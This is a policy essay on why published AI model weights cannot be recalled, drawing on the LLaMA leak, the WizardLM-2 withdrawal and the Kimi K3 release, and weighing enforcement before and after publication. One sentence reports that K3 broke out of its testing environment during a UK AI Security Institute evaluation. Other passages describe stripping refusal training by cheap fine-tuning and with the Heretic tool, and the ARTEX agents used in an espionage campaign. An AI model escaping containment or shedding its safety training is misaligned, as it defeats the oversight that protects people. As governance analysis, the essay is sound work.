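# Why published model weights cannot be recalled, and what that means for enforcement

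## Open weights, copying and the timing of enforcement

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that it learns in training. The developer feeds a program examples (for a language model, an enormous quantity of text), and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the output improves. The weights are saved as files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Copying the files takes only disk space and an internet connection, even though leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts.

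An open-weight release is the publication of a model's weights for anyone to download. The main alternative is a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. Users send it requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. For enforcement, by far the most important distinction is whether the weights leave the developer's machines. On their list, Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are hosted, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 have downloadable weights.

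### What a host controls and a publisher gives up

Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls this gives the provider, who can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. If the provider corrects a fault, every user has the corrected model immediately. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses each of these controls over that copy. The holder can alter the model, build it into other software and pass it on, possibly without the developer's knowledge.

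The benefits of openness also come from users having their own copy of the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) takes from earlier research a list of five properties that distinguish downloadable models. Three of them attract users, namely broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model on one's own machine. The other two are the publisher's inability to withdraw access and its inability to monitor how people use the model. Holding the file helps a hospital that wants to keep patient records off other firms' servers, and it also helps a criminal who wants no record of his requests.

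Built-in safeguards do not make up for the inability to recall published weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of new examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Safeguards on hosted models can fail too, and other researchers removed a closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service. However, the provider of a hosted model can detect such an attack and withdraw the modified model.

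A publisher's licence can forbid certain uses, but it only restrains people who can be found and who fear a lawsuit. Some engineers want firmer control through encrypted weights that run only after an authorised decryption step, which would restore a kind of off switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such methods promising but note that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the leading models. They describe open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This judgement is somewhat more credible because several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights and has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

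### How a file spreads

Many open-weight releases begin on a model platform such as Hugging Face, where developers post models much as programmers post code. Visitors download the files to a laptop, a university cluster or a company's rented servers, and some upload them again under their own names. A mirror is a copy that someone other than the original publisher offers for download. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* is a mirror page with the 96 weight files of a large Chinese model, stored by a user other than the developer.

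If the developer then deletes the first page, the platform removes the files from its servers and the link stops working, but the copies remain. A program running the model reads the weights from a local disk and doesn't need to contact the platform, so a user who downloaded the files last week may not notice that the page is gone. A mirror on the same platform stays up until its owner or the platform removes it. Weights leaked without the developer's consent spread in the same way, as those of Meta's LLaMA model did in 2023.

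Torrents let people share a file without a hosting platform. Downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The person who creates a torrent runs a program that cuts the file into pieces, computes a short digital fingerprint of each and stores the fingerprints in a small description file. A downloader's program collects pieces from different people, checks each against its fingerprint and starts to pass on those it already has. Someone who has the whole file and keeps uploading it is called a seeder, and the people sharing a file at any given time are called a swarm.

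Most swarms use a server called a tracker, which tells participants one another's addresses, but closing the tracker need not end the swarm. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), a Korean account of a members' archive for open models, explains that a torrent's identity depends on the description of the file, not on the tracker's address, so another tracker can bring the same holders together under the same identity. The original publisher can also release a model by torrent, as the French firm Mistral AI did with Mixtral 8x7B, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

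A torrent works only as long as somebody seeds it. Pirate Face, a site that mirrors Hugging Face models, promises in *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* that nobody can ever take its links down, but its own list showed a single seeder for a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model. The site's torrents also draw directly on Hugging Face, so part of their apparent resilience comes from the host whose disappearance they are meant to survive. The archive that PyTorchKR describes gives members extra credit for keeping a model with only one live copy, which suggests that some models have few copies. When PyTorchKR checked, the originals that its catalogue pointed to were all still online, so no deletion had yet tested the archive. Counts of seeders and live copies include only people who are offering the file at that moment, so they miss complete copies on unplugged disks.

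People also rename copies. Rakuten AI 3.0 was launched as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, but its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A search for files labelled "DeepSeek" could have missed it. An altered model may still have the ability that made someone want to remove the original.

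The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that open-weight releases are irreversible and that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". People who quote this tend to leave out the report's qualification that when platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a model, they create a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still get the model if someone has stored or rehosted a copy. Removing a download page is therefore different from recalling a model, which strictly means removing every usable copy of the published weights.

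### The odds of deleting every copy

A small calculation shows why recall is so much harder than takedown. Suppose there are *n* copies, and an enforcer (the government, court or group of states that tries to stop or punish a release) deletes each with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them go is *d* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *d*^*n*. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

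1 − *d*^*n*.

With *d* = 0.99, a success rate that few police forces achieve, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 10% for 10 copies, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. The table gives the corresponding figures for a weaker and a stronger enforcer.

| Chance of deleting each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.99% | nearly 100% |
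| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

One surviving copy is enough to start the spread again, so an enforcer has to remove every copy. To have a 99% chance of removing all of 1,000 copies, the enforcer's chance of missing any given copy must be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Cutting that failure rate to a tenth lets the enforcer handle only ten times as many copies with the same chance of removing them all.

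Real copies are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the chance that one survives. Many copies sit on the same few platforms. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread over ten platforms, and each platform has a 0.99 probability of obeying a removal order and deleting everything it holds. The chance that at least one copy survives is then about 10%, compared with over 99.99% if each copy were removed independently with the same probability. The chance of survival depends on the number of separate places an enforcer must reach, which can be far smaller than the number of files. Pirate Face, for example, relies on Hugging Face.

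The copies also differ in how easily anyone can find them. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the separate chances of deletion, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − *d*₁*d*₂…*d*ₙ (still assuming independence). A single copy that the enforcer cannot find, such as one on a disk in a drawer, raises that chance to 100%. News of a coming removal may well increase *n*, because the archive that PyTorchKR describes exists to keep the models most likely to vanish. For a popular model, I expect hidden disks to matter more than shared platforms, but for an obscure one it could easily be the reverse.

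Nobody knows *n* for any widely used model, and download figures are a poor substitute. According to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026), Hugging Face reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. That total covers over 460 models and counts repeat downloads, such as those by a server that fetches the same file at every restart. The number of distinct copies must be much lower, but it would have to be lower by a factor of millions for the figures in the table to be at all encouraging for an enforcer. By contrast, GitHub argued in a comment quoted by NTIA that most material on the internet stays obscure by default, and that a file becomes widely available only if platforms and their users spread it.

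### How long a download takes

Even the largest open models can be downloaded within hours on a fast connection, so file size gives an enforcer little time to act. A file of 1.4 terabytes (11.2 trillion bits) takes about three hours to download at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, and about 19 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a speed within reach of data centres. A household line of 100 megabits a second would need about 31 hours, and crowded servers slow every download. This file size is realistic for the largest open models. Kimi K3, for example, is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

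The number of copies can also grow exponentially. Suppose the publisher and every later holder each pass the 1.4-terabyte file to one new person at a time over 1-gigabit connections. The number of holders doubles about every three hours and reaches 128 in under 22 hours. Real swarms are less orderly, and most downloaders never share. Still, at 128 copies, the enforcer with a 99% success rate per copy has a 72% chance of missing at least one, even if the legal process takes less than a day. An enforcer who first learns of a release from its announcement has only hours to act, perhaps minutes.

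### Before, during and after publication

The releaser is the firm, state or person who publishes the weights. An enforcer who wants to stop a releaser can act during training, at publication or afterwards.

During training there are no finished weights to copy, and a large run needs many chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Regulators measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, which is a rough proxy for the model's power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An enforcer can order a run to stop. A narrower option is to shape what the model learns. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never acquired, although a user can still give it dangerous information later.

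Once the weights exist but before they are published, only a few people have them. At this stage the enforcer can require a licence or ask a court to forbid the upload. Both are prior restraints, meaning legal orders or licence rules that forbid a publication before it is made. Releasers can also hold back voluntarily. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses defined danger thresholds. If the danger is discovered only after release, their framework relies on measures by platforms and other downstream firms, since the release cannot be undone.

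After release, the enforcer can fine or prosecute the releaser, order platforms to remove pages and pressure the companies that rent out computing power. Enforcement may be easier at this stage if the model is large. NTIA observes that users of large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown demands work.

Prevention makes a release impossible or unlawful before it happens, by stopping the training or the publication. Deterrence threatens punishment after a release, to persuade the releaser not to go ahead. The two are easy to confuse because successful deterrence also takes effect before publication. A recent case is close to the border between the two. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without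 its weights, after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of certain attacks. The ban was still a draft, so Alibaba was not bound by it. The firm may have acted in anticipation of a rule, or for commercial reasons that happened to coincide with the proposal.

The failure of recall gives weaker support than it seems to the conclusion, often drawn from it, that an enforcer can stop a dangerous release only by preventing it before publication. A release cannot be undone, but the threat of punishment may still deter it. The law relies heavily on that threat to discourage murder, which cannot be undone either. Whether the threat would deter releasers depends on who they are, what they stand to lose and whether they believe the enforcer will follow through.

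The conclusion would be weaker if an enforcer had recovered published weights completely, or so nearly that only a handful of people could still run the model. It would also be weaker if there were evidence that limits on hosting and hardware remove most of the danger even while the files survive. The same is true if threats reliably kept releasers from publishing, since a credible penalty would then achieve the same result as prevention with fewer resources.

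Early action also has drawbacks, because it affects harmless releases as well as dangerous ones and requires the enforcer to judge a model that few outsiders have examined. In 2024, NTIA did not find enough evidence to justify restrictions on open weights. It acknowledged that evidence of risk might arise only after the models were released, but said that any restriction would work best on models not yet widely released. An enforcer who waits for proof may therefore get it too late to act on it.

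The conclusion could also fail in practice if enforcers can seldom act early. Preventing a release requires a legal power, a court or agency willing to use it, and enough time between the first sign that the release is coming and the moment the weights can be downloaded. If that time is usually shorter than a government needs to obtain an order, enforcers cannot follow the advice to act before publication, even if the reasoning about copies is sound.

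## Two attempts to take weights back: LLaMA and WizardLM-2

In March 2023 Meta tried to stop the spread of LLaMA, a language model whose weights it had never offered to the general public. Meta was slow and had to pursue copies in other people's hands, but it could argue that nobody had permission to share them. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2, realised that it had skipped a required safety test, and deleted the model within hours. The team controlled the original pages, but it had already given everyone permission to copy the model.

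### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes the model as a way to help researchers who lack large amounts of computing power. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta made the code public but sent the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, and its licence ruled out commercial use, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported.

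The restriction held for a week. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and several torrents were soon available, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Somebody proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, as Willison noted in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. Meta did not deny the leak but refused to discuss its origin or authenticity with reporters. The machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

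Meta's quickest countermove was to close a download link. The leaker had accidentally left in the torrent the personal link that Meta sent when it approved their application. The independent researcher Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, found that the link still worked and published a short script on GitHub that used it. The script fetched all four models, 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes, while the torrent took about six hours. Meta closed the link a couple of hours after the script appeared. Presser then put a full set of the files on rented storage and pointed the script there. He had also given his files to a torrent program, which began seeding at once, which meant their fingerprints matched those of the leaked set.

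The link was unique to one applicant, so Meta could presumably identify whose access had leaked. Knowing this might have helped Meta punish someone, but it would not have removed the leaked files from circulation.

Meta also wrote to platforms. In the week after the leak, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted a notice about one user's LLaMA page, which was offline when Vice looked. Meta had asked for the page's removal, calling it an unauthorised distribution of company property. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub's staff, but it seems more likely to have come from Hugging Face, since it concerned a "published model" and Delangue warned users at the same time not to upload LLaMA weights.

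### The notice to GitHub

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice through a contractor, OpSec Online. The contractor listed only the address of Presser's script but added that most of its forks (other users' copies of the project) infringed too. Because there were more than 100 forks and the complaint covered most or all of them, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

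The 403 repositories held Presser's short script and page of instructions, not the weights. The weights were in his rented storage, in the torrents and on the disks of people who had already downloaded them, and OpSec's notice listed none of those places. Anyone who had saved the script could presumably keep using it for as long as the storage stayed up. At the speed Presser measured, one connection running without a break could have made about 249 complete copies in the seventeen days before Meta wrote to GitHub.

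Even the removal of the script did not last. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law behind such notices, lets the affected user reply with a counter-notice. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court first. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which relays a Business Insider report, the user sent a counter-notice, GitHub restored the content and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. SourcePulse's *llama-dl*, an entry in a directory of code projects, still linked to the script on GitHub in early 2026 and listed it with 4,143 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

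The counter-notice argued that copyright did not cover the material. A draft dated 31 March, posted on GitHub with the name and address left blank, shows how the argument might have run, though the version GitHub received may have differed. The draft argues that LLaMA was trained on public data, that facts and ideas are free for anyone to use, and that weights are a functional product of calculation rather than creative expression. The first point is weak because text that anyone can read online may still be under copyright. The last is more serious, and Meta would have had to answer it in a lawsuit. Meta did not sue, so the question was left open.

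An enforcer with a clear statutory power over dangerous models would not have this weakness. It could order GitHub to keep the script down permanently, but it would be no more able to remove the torrents than Meta was.

### What people built in the meantime

By the time Meta wrote to GitHub, LLaMA was running on phones. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) recorded the first days as they happened. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduces a leaked memo by a Google researcher that includes a longer chronology. The cost of Alpaca in the table below is from The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). A token is a word or a piece of a word.

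| Date in 2023 | What people did with LLaMA | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Ran the smallest version on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer | 10 seconds per token |
| 13 March | Alpaca: trained it to follow instructions | under $600 |
| 14 March | Ran it on a Pixel 5 phone | 1 second per token |
| 18 March | Ran it on a MacBook without a graphics chip | fast enough for practical use |
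| 28 March | LLaMA-Adapter: added image input | one hour of training |
| 30 March | Vicuna: a chatbot | $300 |
| 3 April | Koala: a chatbot | $100 |

(The memo puts Vicuna at 19 March, but the web address of the team's own announcement gives 30 March.)

Much of this depended on quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but loses some quality. Before quantization became common, lack of hardware looked like a barrier. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using the leaked model, since most people could not run the largest version. Three days after that report, the smallest version ran on a Raspberry Pi. The largest needed much more powerful hardware, but by 5 March Presser had already quoted a user who was running it on one rented data-centre chip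 for $1.50 an hour.

The Google researcher wanted his employer to publish its own small models, so he had a reason to make the achievements sound impressive, and he conceded that Vicuna's test method was "suspect". Patel and Ahmad disagreed with his conclusions. But only the dates matter for the question of recall, and Willison recorded the earliest ones independently.

The memo also describes a technical change that would have complicated any recall. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights. Low-rank adaptation, which takes less computation, keeps the original weights fixed and stores the changes in a separate, much smaller file. People could share these files without sharing anything of Meta's, so the researcher considered them independent of Meta's licence. The files are useless without the original weights, so deleting every copy of LLaMA would have disabled them too,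 but a single remaining copy would have been enough to use them all.

Stanford's Alpaca shows the difference between hosted and published models. The researchers hosted a public demo and ended it on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". This ended everyone's access to the demo, but the source code stayed public, The Stanford Daily reported.

Early evidence of harm from the leak was thin. Hawley (2023) and Richard Blumenthal, the senior members of a US Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive on 6 June. They warned that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder as misuse of LLaMA itself. They added that LLaMA would write a letter impersonating a son who needs money, which ChatGPT refused to do. None of their nine questions asked Meta to get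 the weights back. They asked how it had assessed the risk beforehand, what it had done to limit the damage and whether it would change its policies.

### WizardLM-2

Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia announced three WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, has 141 billion weights. The team made it by fine-tuning a model that Mistral AI had released days earlier. They then deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face.

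The team explained the withdrawal in a post on X on 16 April, which Android Authority reproduces. They apologised and wrote that they had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process": toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. They said they had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve a model before anyone publishes it, according to an employee whose account appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media for *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

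The exact length of time WizardLM-2 was available is uncertain. 404 Media reported "a few hours", and the other reports are no more precise. The announcement is dated 15 April and the apology 16 April, so the model was available for less than two days, and probably much less.

A few hours were enough for several people to download WizardLM-2 and post it again. At two bytes per weight, the largest model is about 282 gigabytes, which would take roughly two hours to download at the speed Presser recorded for LLaMA. The main copy is alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* on Hugging Face, whose file history goes back to 16 April, the day of the apology. A user called lucyknada posted the 7-billion-weight version, and the description of another re-upload on Hugging Face directs readers to it. Canuma's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* is a compressed version made from yet another re-upload.

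Commercial hosts also kept serving the model. OctoAI had put it online just before the withdrawal and invited customers to try it afterwards. Featherless still offered alpindale's copy in May 2026, on a page titled *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024). The OSAI Index, which records how open different models are, lists a download through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

The re-uploaders attached the Apache 2.0 licence, which also appears in alpindale's copy of the team's model description. This standard software licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the material, and its copyright permission is irrevocable. Microsoft might have argued that researchers who skipped a mandatory approval had no authority to grant such a licence. Whether or not it did, alpindale's copy was still online in July 2026 and had 9,808 downloads in the preceding month. The researchers had promised to finish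 the test and release the model again, as teiss reported in *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, but in June 2026 the team's own account, Hugging Face's *WizardLM*, showed no public models. The researchers did not erase all their work, and a separate page, Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team*, has listed ten models, including the older WizardCoder.

The main copy is on Hugging Face, so one successful request to that company would have taken it down. WizardLM-2 therefore shows what happens when a publisher deletes its own pages, but it is weak evidence of how a determined attempt to remove other people's copies would turn out.

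WizardLM-2 may not have been especially toxic. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the testing firm Vijil gave it a score of 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model it was built on. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2 and had an interest in a good result. Its table also gives 92.93 for an older Mistral model trained to follow instructions, apparently by mistake, because that model's nine category scores average 98.49, slightly better than WizardLM-2. Nothing in these results suggests that the surviving copies were much worse than models people could already download, though Microsoft's own board might have looked for other dangers.

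### What the takedowns did to the number of users

Neither publisher could count the users, so any estimate of the effect is rough. For LLaMA, there is no public figure even for how many researchers Meta approved, and the senators had to ask for it. GitHub acted after people had already put the model on phones and laptops, and it targeted only one of several ways to download it, though a convenient one. Its action may have made the files somewhat harder to find for a few weeks for people who wanted a one-line download and did not use torrents.

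The legal threat probably affected companies more than individuals. The Google researcher thought licences had this uneven effect because prosecuting individuals was impractical. Some developers responded by looking for alternatives to LLaMA. In late March the chip company Cerebras published models it had trained from scratch, and in April the Open Assistant project showed that its training data also worked with a model unrelated to LLaMA. By then, recalling every copy of LLaMA would have had less effect, because people had other models to use.

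Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with the model "still relatively closed to the public at large" but open to every malicious actor who wanted it. He was speaking about the leak, but a partial takedown has the same problem, because the people who give up when a page disappears, or who respect a licence, are mostly not the people enforcers worry about. Casual offenders are an exception, since they may well give up too.

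Withdrawing WizardLM-2 at first increased demand. OctoAI observed "a surge in interest" as Reddit users went looking for a model they assumed was toxic, and many people mirrored it. Over two years, the withdrawal could easily have reduced use, because an official Microsoft page would have been easier to find than a stranger's re-upload, and the team would probably have published corrections and a successor. But it clearly did not reduce use to near zero. One copy has nearly 10,000 monthly downloads, which is a lot for a two-year-old model, even though repeat downloads inflate the figure.

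Speed therefore helped Microsoft's team less than one might expect. The team acted within hours, but businesses could use the remaining copies with little legal worry. Meta took weeks to act, though its weights remained legally awkward for businesses. A publisher that acted quickly and could forbid redistribution might have done better than either, particularly if Hugging Face had cooperated from the first hour, but it would still have had to deal with the torrents.

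### Weights that do become hard to find

LLaMA and WizardLM-2 are a biased sample. People know about them partly because the copies survived and the failure made a good story. If twenty people download an obscure model and its author deletes the page a week later, the model may vanish without anyone writing about it. Famous cases therefore make withdrawal seem to fail more often than it does.

A withdrawal is much more likely to succeed when few people have downloaded the model. Suppose that one downloader in a hundred would repost it. A withdrawal after 20 downloads would then leave no public copy about 82% of the time, though private copies may remain, while a withdrawal after 1,000 downloads would almost never succeed. Withdrawing a model quickly helps mainly by keeping the number of downloads low, which it did not do for WizardLM-2 because many people were watching for the release.

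One of the WizardLM-2 models may be a partial counterexample. The team described three models, of 8x22B, 70 billion and 7 billion weights. alpindale's page holds the first and links to a copy of the last, but gives no link for the 70-billion version. One plausible reason is that the team had announced this model but not yet uploaded it. If so, the withdrawal prevented its release, and there were no published weights to recall.

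A dispute from May 2026 shows that a publisher can get a cooperative project to take models down. Heretic is a free-software project whose program strips the refusal training from language models. After a legal notice from Meta, the project removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, an unsigned report on a small trade site that should be read with some caution. Some of those files may now be hard to get, but anyone with Heretic's software, which the removal didn't affect, and a Llama model can make a similar derivative. The notice also gave the project a reason to make the next removal harder, and it opened a mirror on Codeberg, a German code-hosting site, and began work on keeping its models available without relying on any one provider.

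Obsolescence reduces use more reliably than any of these takedowns, although it does not delete anything. Heretic mocked Meta for defending models that ranked behind 168 others on a public leaderboard. In 2023 Presser made a similar point about GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights that people had called dangerous in 2019 and that hardly anyone cared about four years later. As better models appear, fewer people download, share or use an old one. Canuma's compressed WizardLM-2 had nine downloads in a month, but anyone who wanted it could still get it. Obsolescence also takes years, so it offers no protection in the first months after a release, when a dangerous model would be ahead of the alternatives and defenders would have had the least time to prepare.

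## What can still be restricted after publication: Kimi K3

An enforcer who cannot delete a file may still be able to stop people from using it. A large model needs a powerful computer, and the companies that own such computers are few and easy to find. If controls on these companies prevented most of the harm, an enforcer could wait until a published model proved dangerous before acting. Kimi K3 is a good test of this idea because it is so large. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, and that independent measures place it within one generation of the leading US models.

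### The computer K3 needs

The files for K3 come to 1,560.94 gigabytes, as the cloud company Hyperstack found when it downloaded them. Spheron, which also rents out chips, calculates that a server with eight of NVIDIA's 192-gigabyte B200 chips (1,536 gigabytes in all) falls about 25 gigabytes short and cannot load the model. Moonshot's description on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits (half a byte) per weight. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and just fit on that server. The files are larger partly because Moonshot keeps some of the weights at 16 bits, according to NVIDIA's deployment guide.

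K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token. It contains 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Because those 16 change from token to token, the server has to keep all 896 in fast memory, along with the text it is processing.

| Chips | Total memory | Left over after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 NVIDIA B200 | 1,536 GB | none (25 GB short) |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
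| 16 NVIDIA H200 | 2,256 GB | 695 GB |
| 32 NVIDIA H100 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |

vLLM is a free program for running language models. Its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the easiest choice for running Kimi K3 is one server with eight B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. vLLM's hardware list also includes two servers with the older H200. Runpod, another rental company, says one B300 server is enough for testing and light internal use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a service with many users, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

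Makers seldom publish prices for such servers, but several hundred thousand dollars is a reasonable guess for eight B300s. Renting is much easier. On 28 July, the day after the release, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 chips at $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. A month at that rate costs about $46,000, which a company, a university or a criminal group with some money could afford. Four hours cost $256, so a determined individual could use K3 for an evening. The hardware requirement therefore limits how long and how heavily people can use K3 more than whether they can use it at all.

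### Which models attackers have used

The best evidence that cost matters comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks Chinese hackers. As of August 2026, its researchers had recorded no incidents involving K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. Hackers preferred DeepSeek, which was cheap to run and had weak safeguards against misuse. But K3 had been available for at most five weeks, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence. K3 does seem capable enough to interest attackers, since Ding and Anderson report that it broke out of its testing environment during an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

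DeepSeek was the main model used in a campaign that the US security company CrowdStrike described on 29 October 2026. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and US defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

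The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points. A main agent (a copy of the model that uses tools to work through a task) assigned jobs to other agents, which planned and carried out the steps and recorded what they learned in a shared store. ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 by hand, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

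The number of successful break-ins is less certain than the number of targets. CrowdStrike told a reporter that about 140 organisations were compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Its report confirmed further activity by the intruders at nine organisations.

In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. The US cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200 chips, which together read about 1,190 tokens a second while also writing answers. At that speed, 1.4 billion tokens would take nearly 14 days. In an earlier test, vLLM (2026) ran a DeepSeek model on two B300 chips, and each read 22,476 tokens a second, so the two would finish in under nine hours. As a rough comparison, at Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip per hour, reading the tokens would cost about $10,400 with K3 and $35 with DeepSeek.

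These figures exaggerate the difference between the models, because the DeepSeek test used newer chips and measured only reading. The $2 rate is for older chips and is probably too low for either model. Software can also reuse its processing of text that agents send repeatedly, which would reduce both costs. Still, K3 looks much more expensive for this kind of attack. A government could easily pay $10,400 to read a foreign ministry's mail, but attacking on Vapor Panda's scale would be harder. Even if the average target took only a tenth as much reading, 200 targets in 11 days would occupy about 400 of the B200 chips.

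CrowdStrike's finding is limited evidence about downloaded weights. The group may have run models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, but this is not certain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a different attacker who used DeepSeek and Qwen through the developers' own services, where a provider can cut off a customer. In a separate campaign against schools and universities, described by the security company Kaspersky, the language model ran on the attackers' own server, according to Help Net Security. If the weights were also on that server, no provider could have interfered.

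### Removing the download pages

A takedown may do little against prepared attackers, as the ARTEX case shows. Its author made the code unavailable on GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Vapor Panda began using it nine days later. In November the FBI warned that the program was still spreading through copies and a paid version, and researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

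A program like ARTEX is much smaller than K3, so more people will have kept a copy. But K3's files fit on an ordinary 2-terabyte disk, so even people who can't run the model can store it. Moonshot's model description also links to ModelScope, a Chinese platform that a US or European order might not reach.

As with LLaMA, removal would mainly deter casual users and cautious companies, and would not stop anyone who already had a copy or was willing to look for one. Casual users are less of a worry with K3, because someone who gives up when a link fails is unlikely to rent the 32 chips needed to run it.

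### Duties on cloud companies

Two kinds of company can host K3. Some, such as Featherless, run the model themselves and sell access to it, so they have the same controls as the provider of any hosted model. A government could order them to stop offering K3 or to screen requests. Others, such as Runpod, rent out chips on which customers install whatever they like. A government could require these companies to check customers' identities, refuse certain customers or report suspicious use.

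Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Cloud computing is an obvious chokepoint, though US law on it is unsettled. An earlier US proposal to make cloud companies report some foreign customers never took effect. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described growing congressional interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips. By July, the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, wrote that export controls had expanded to cover remote cloud services.

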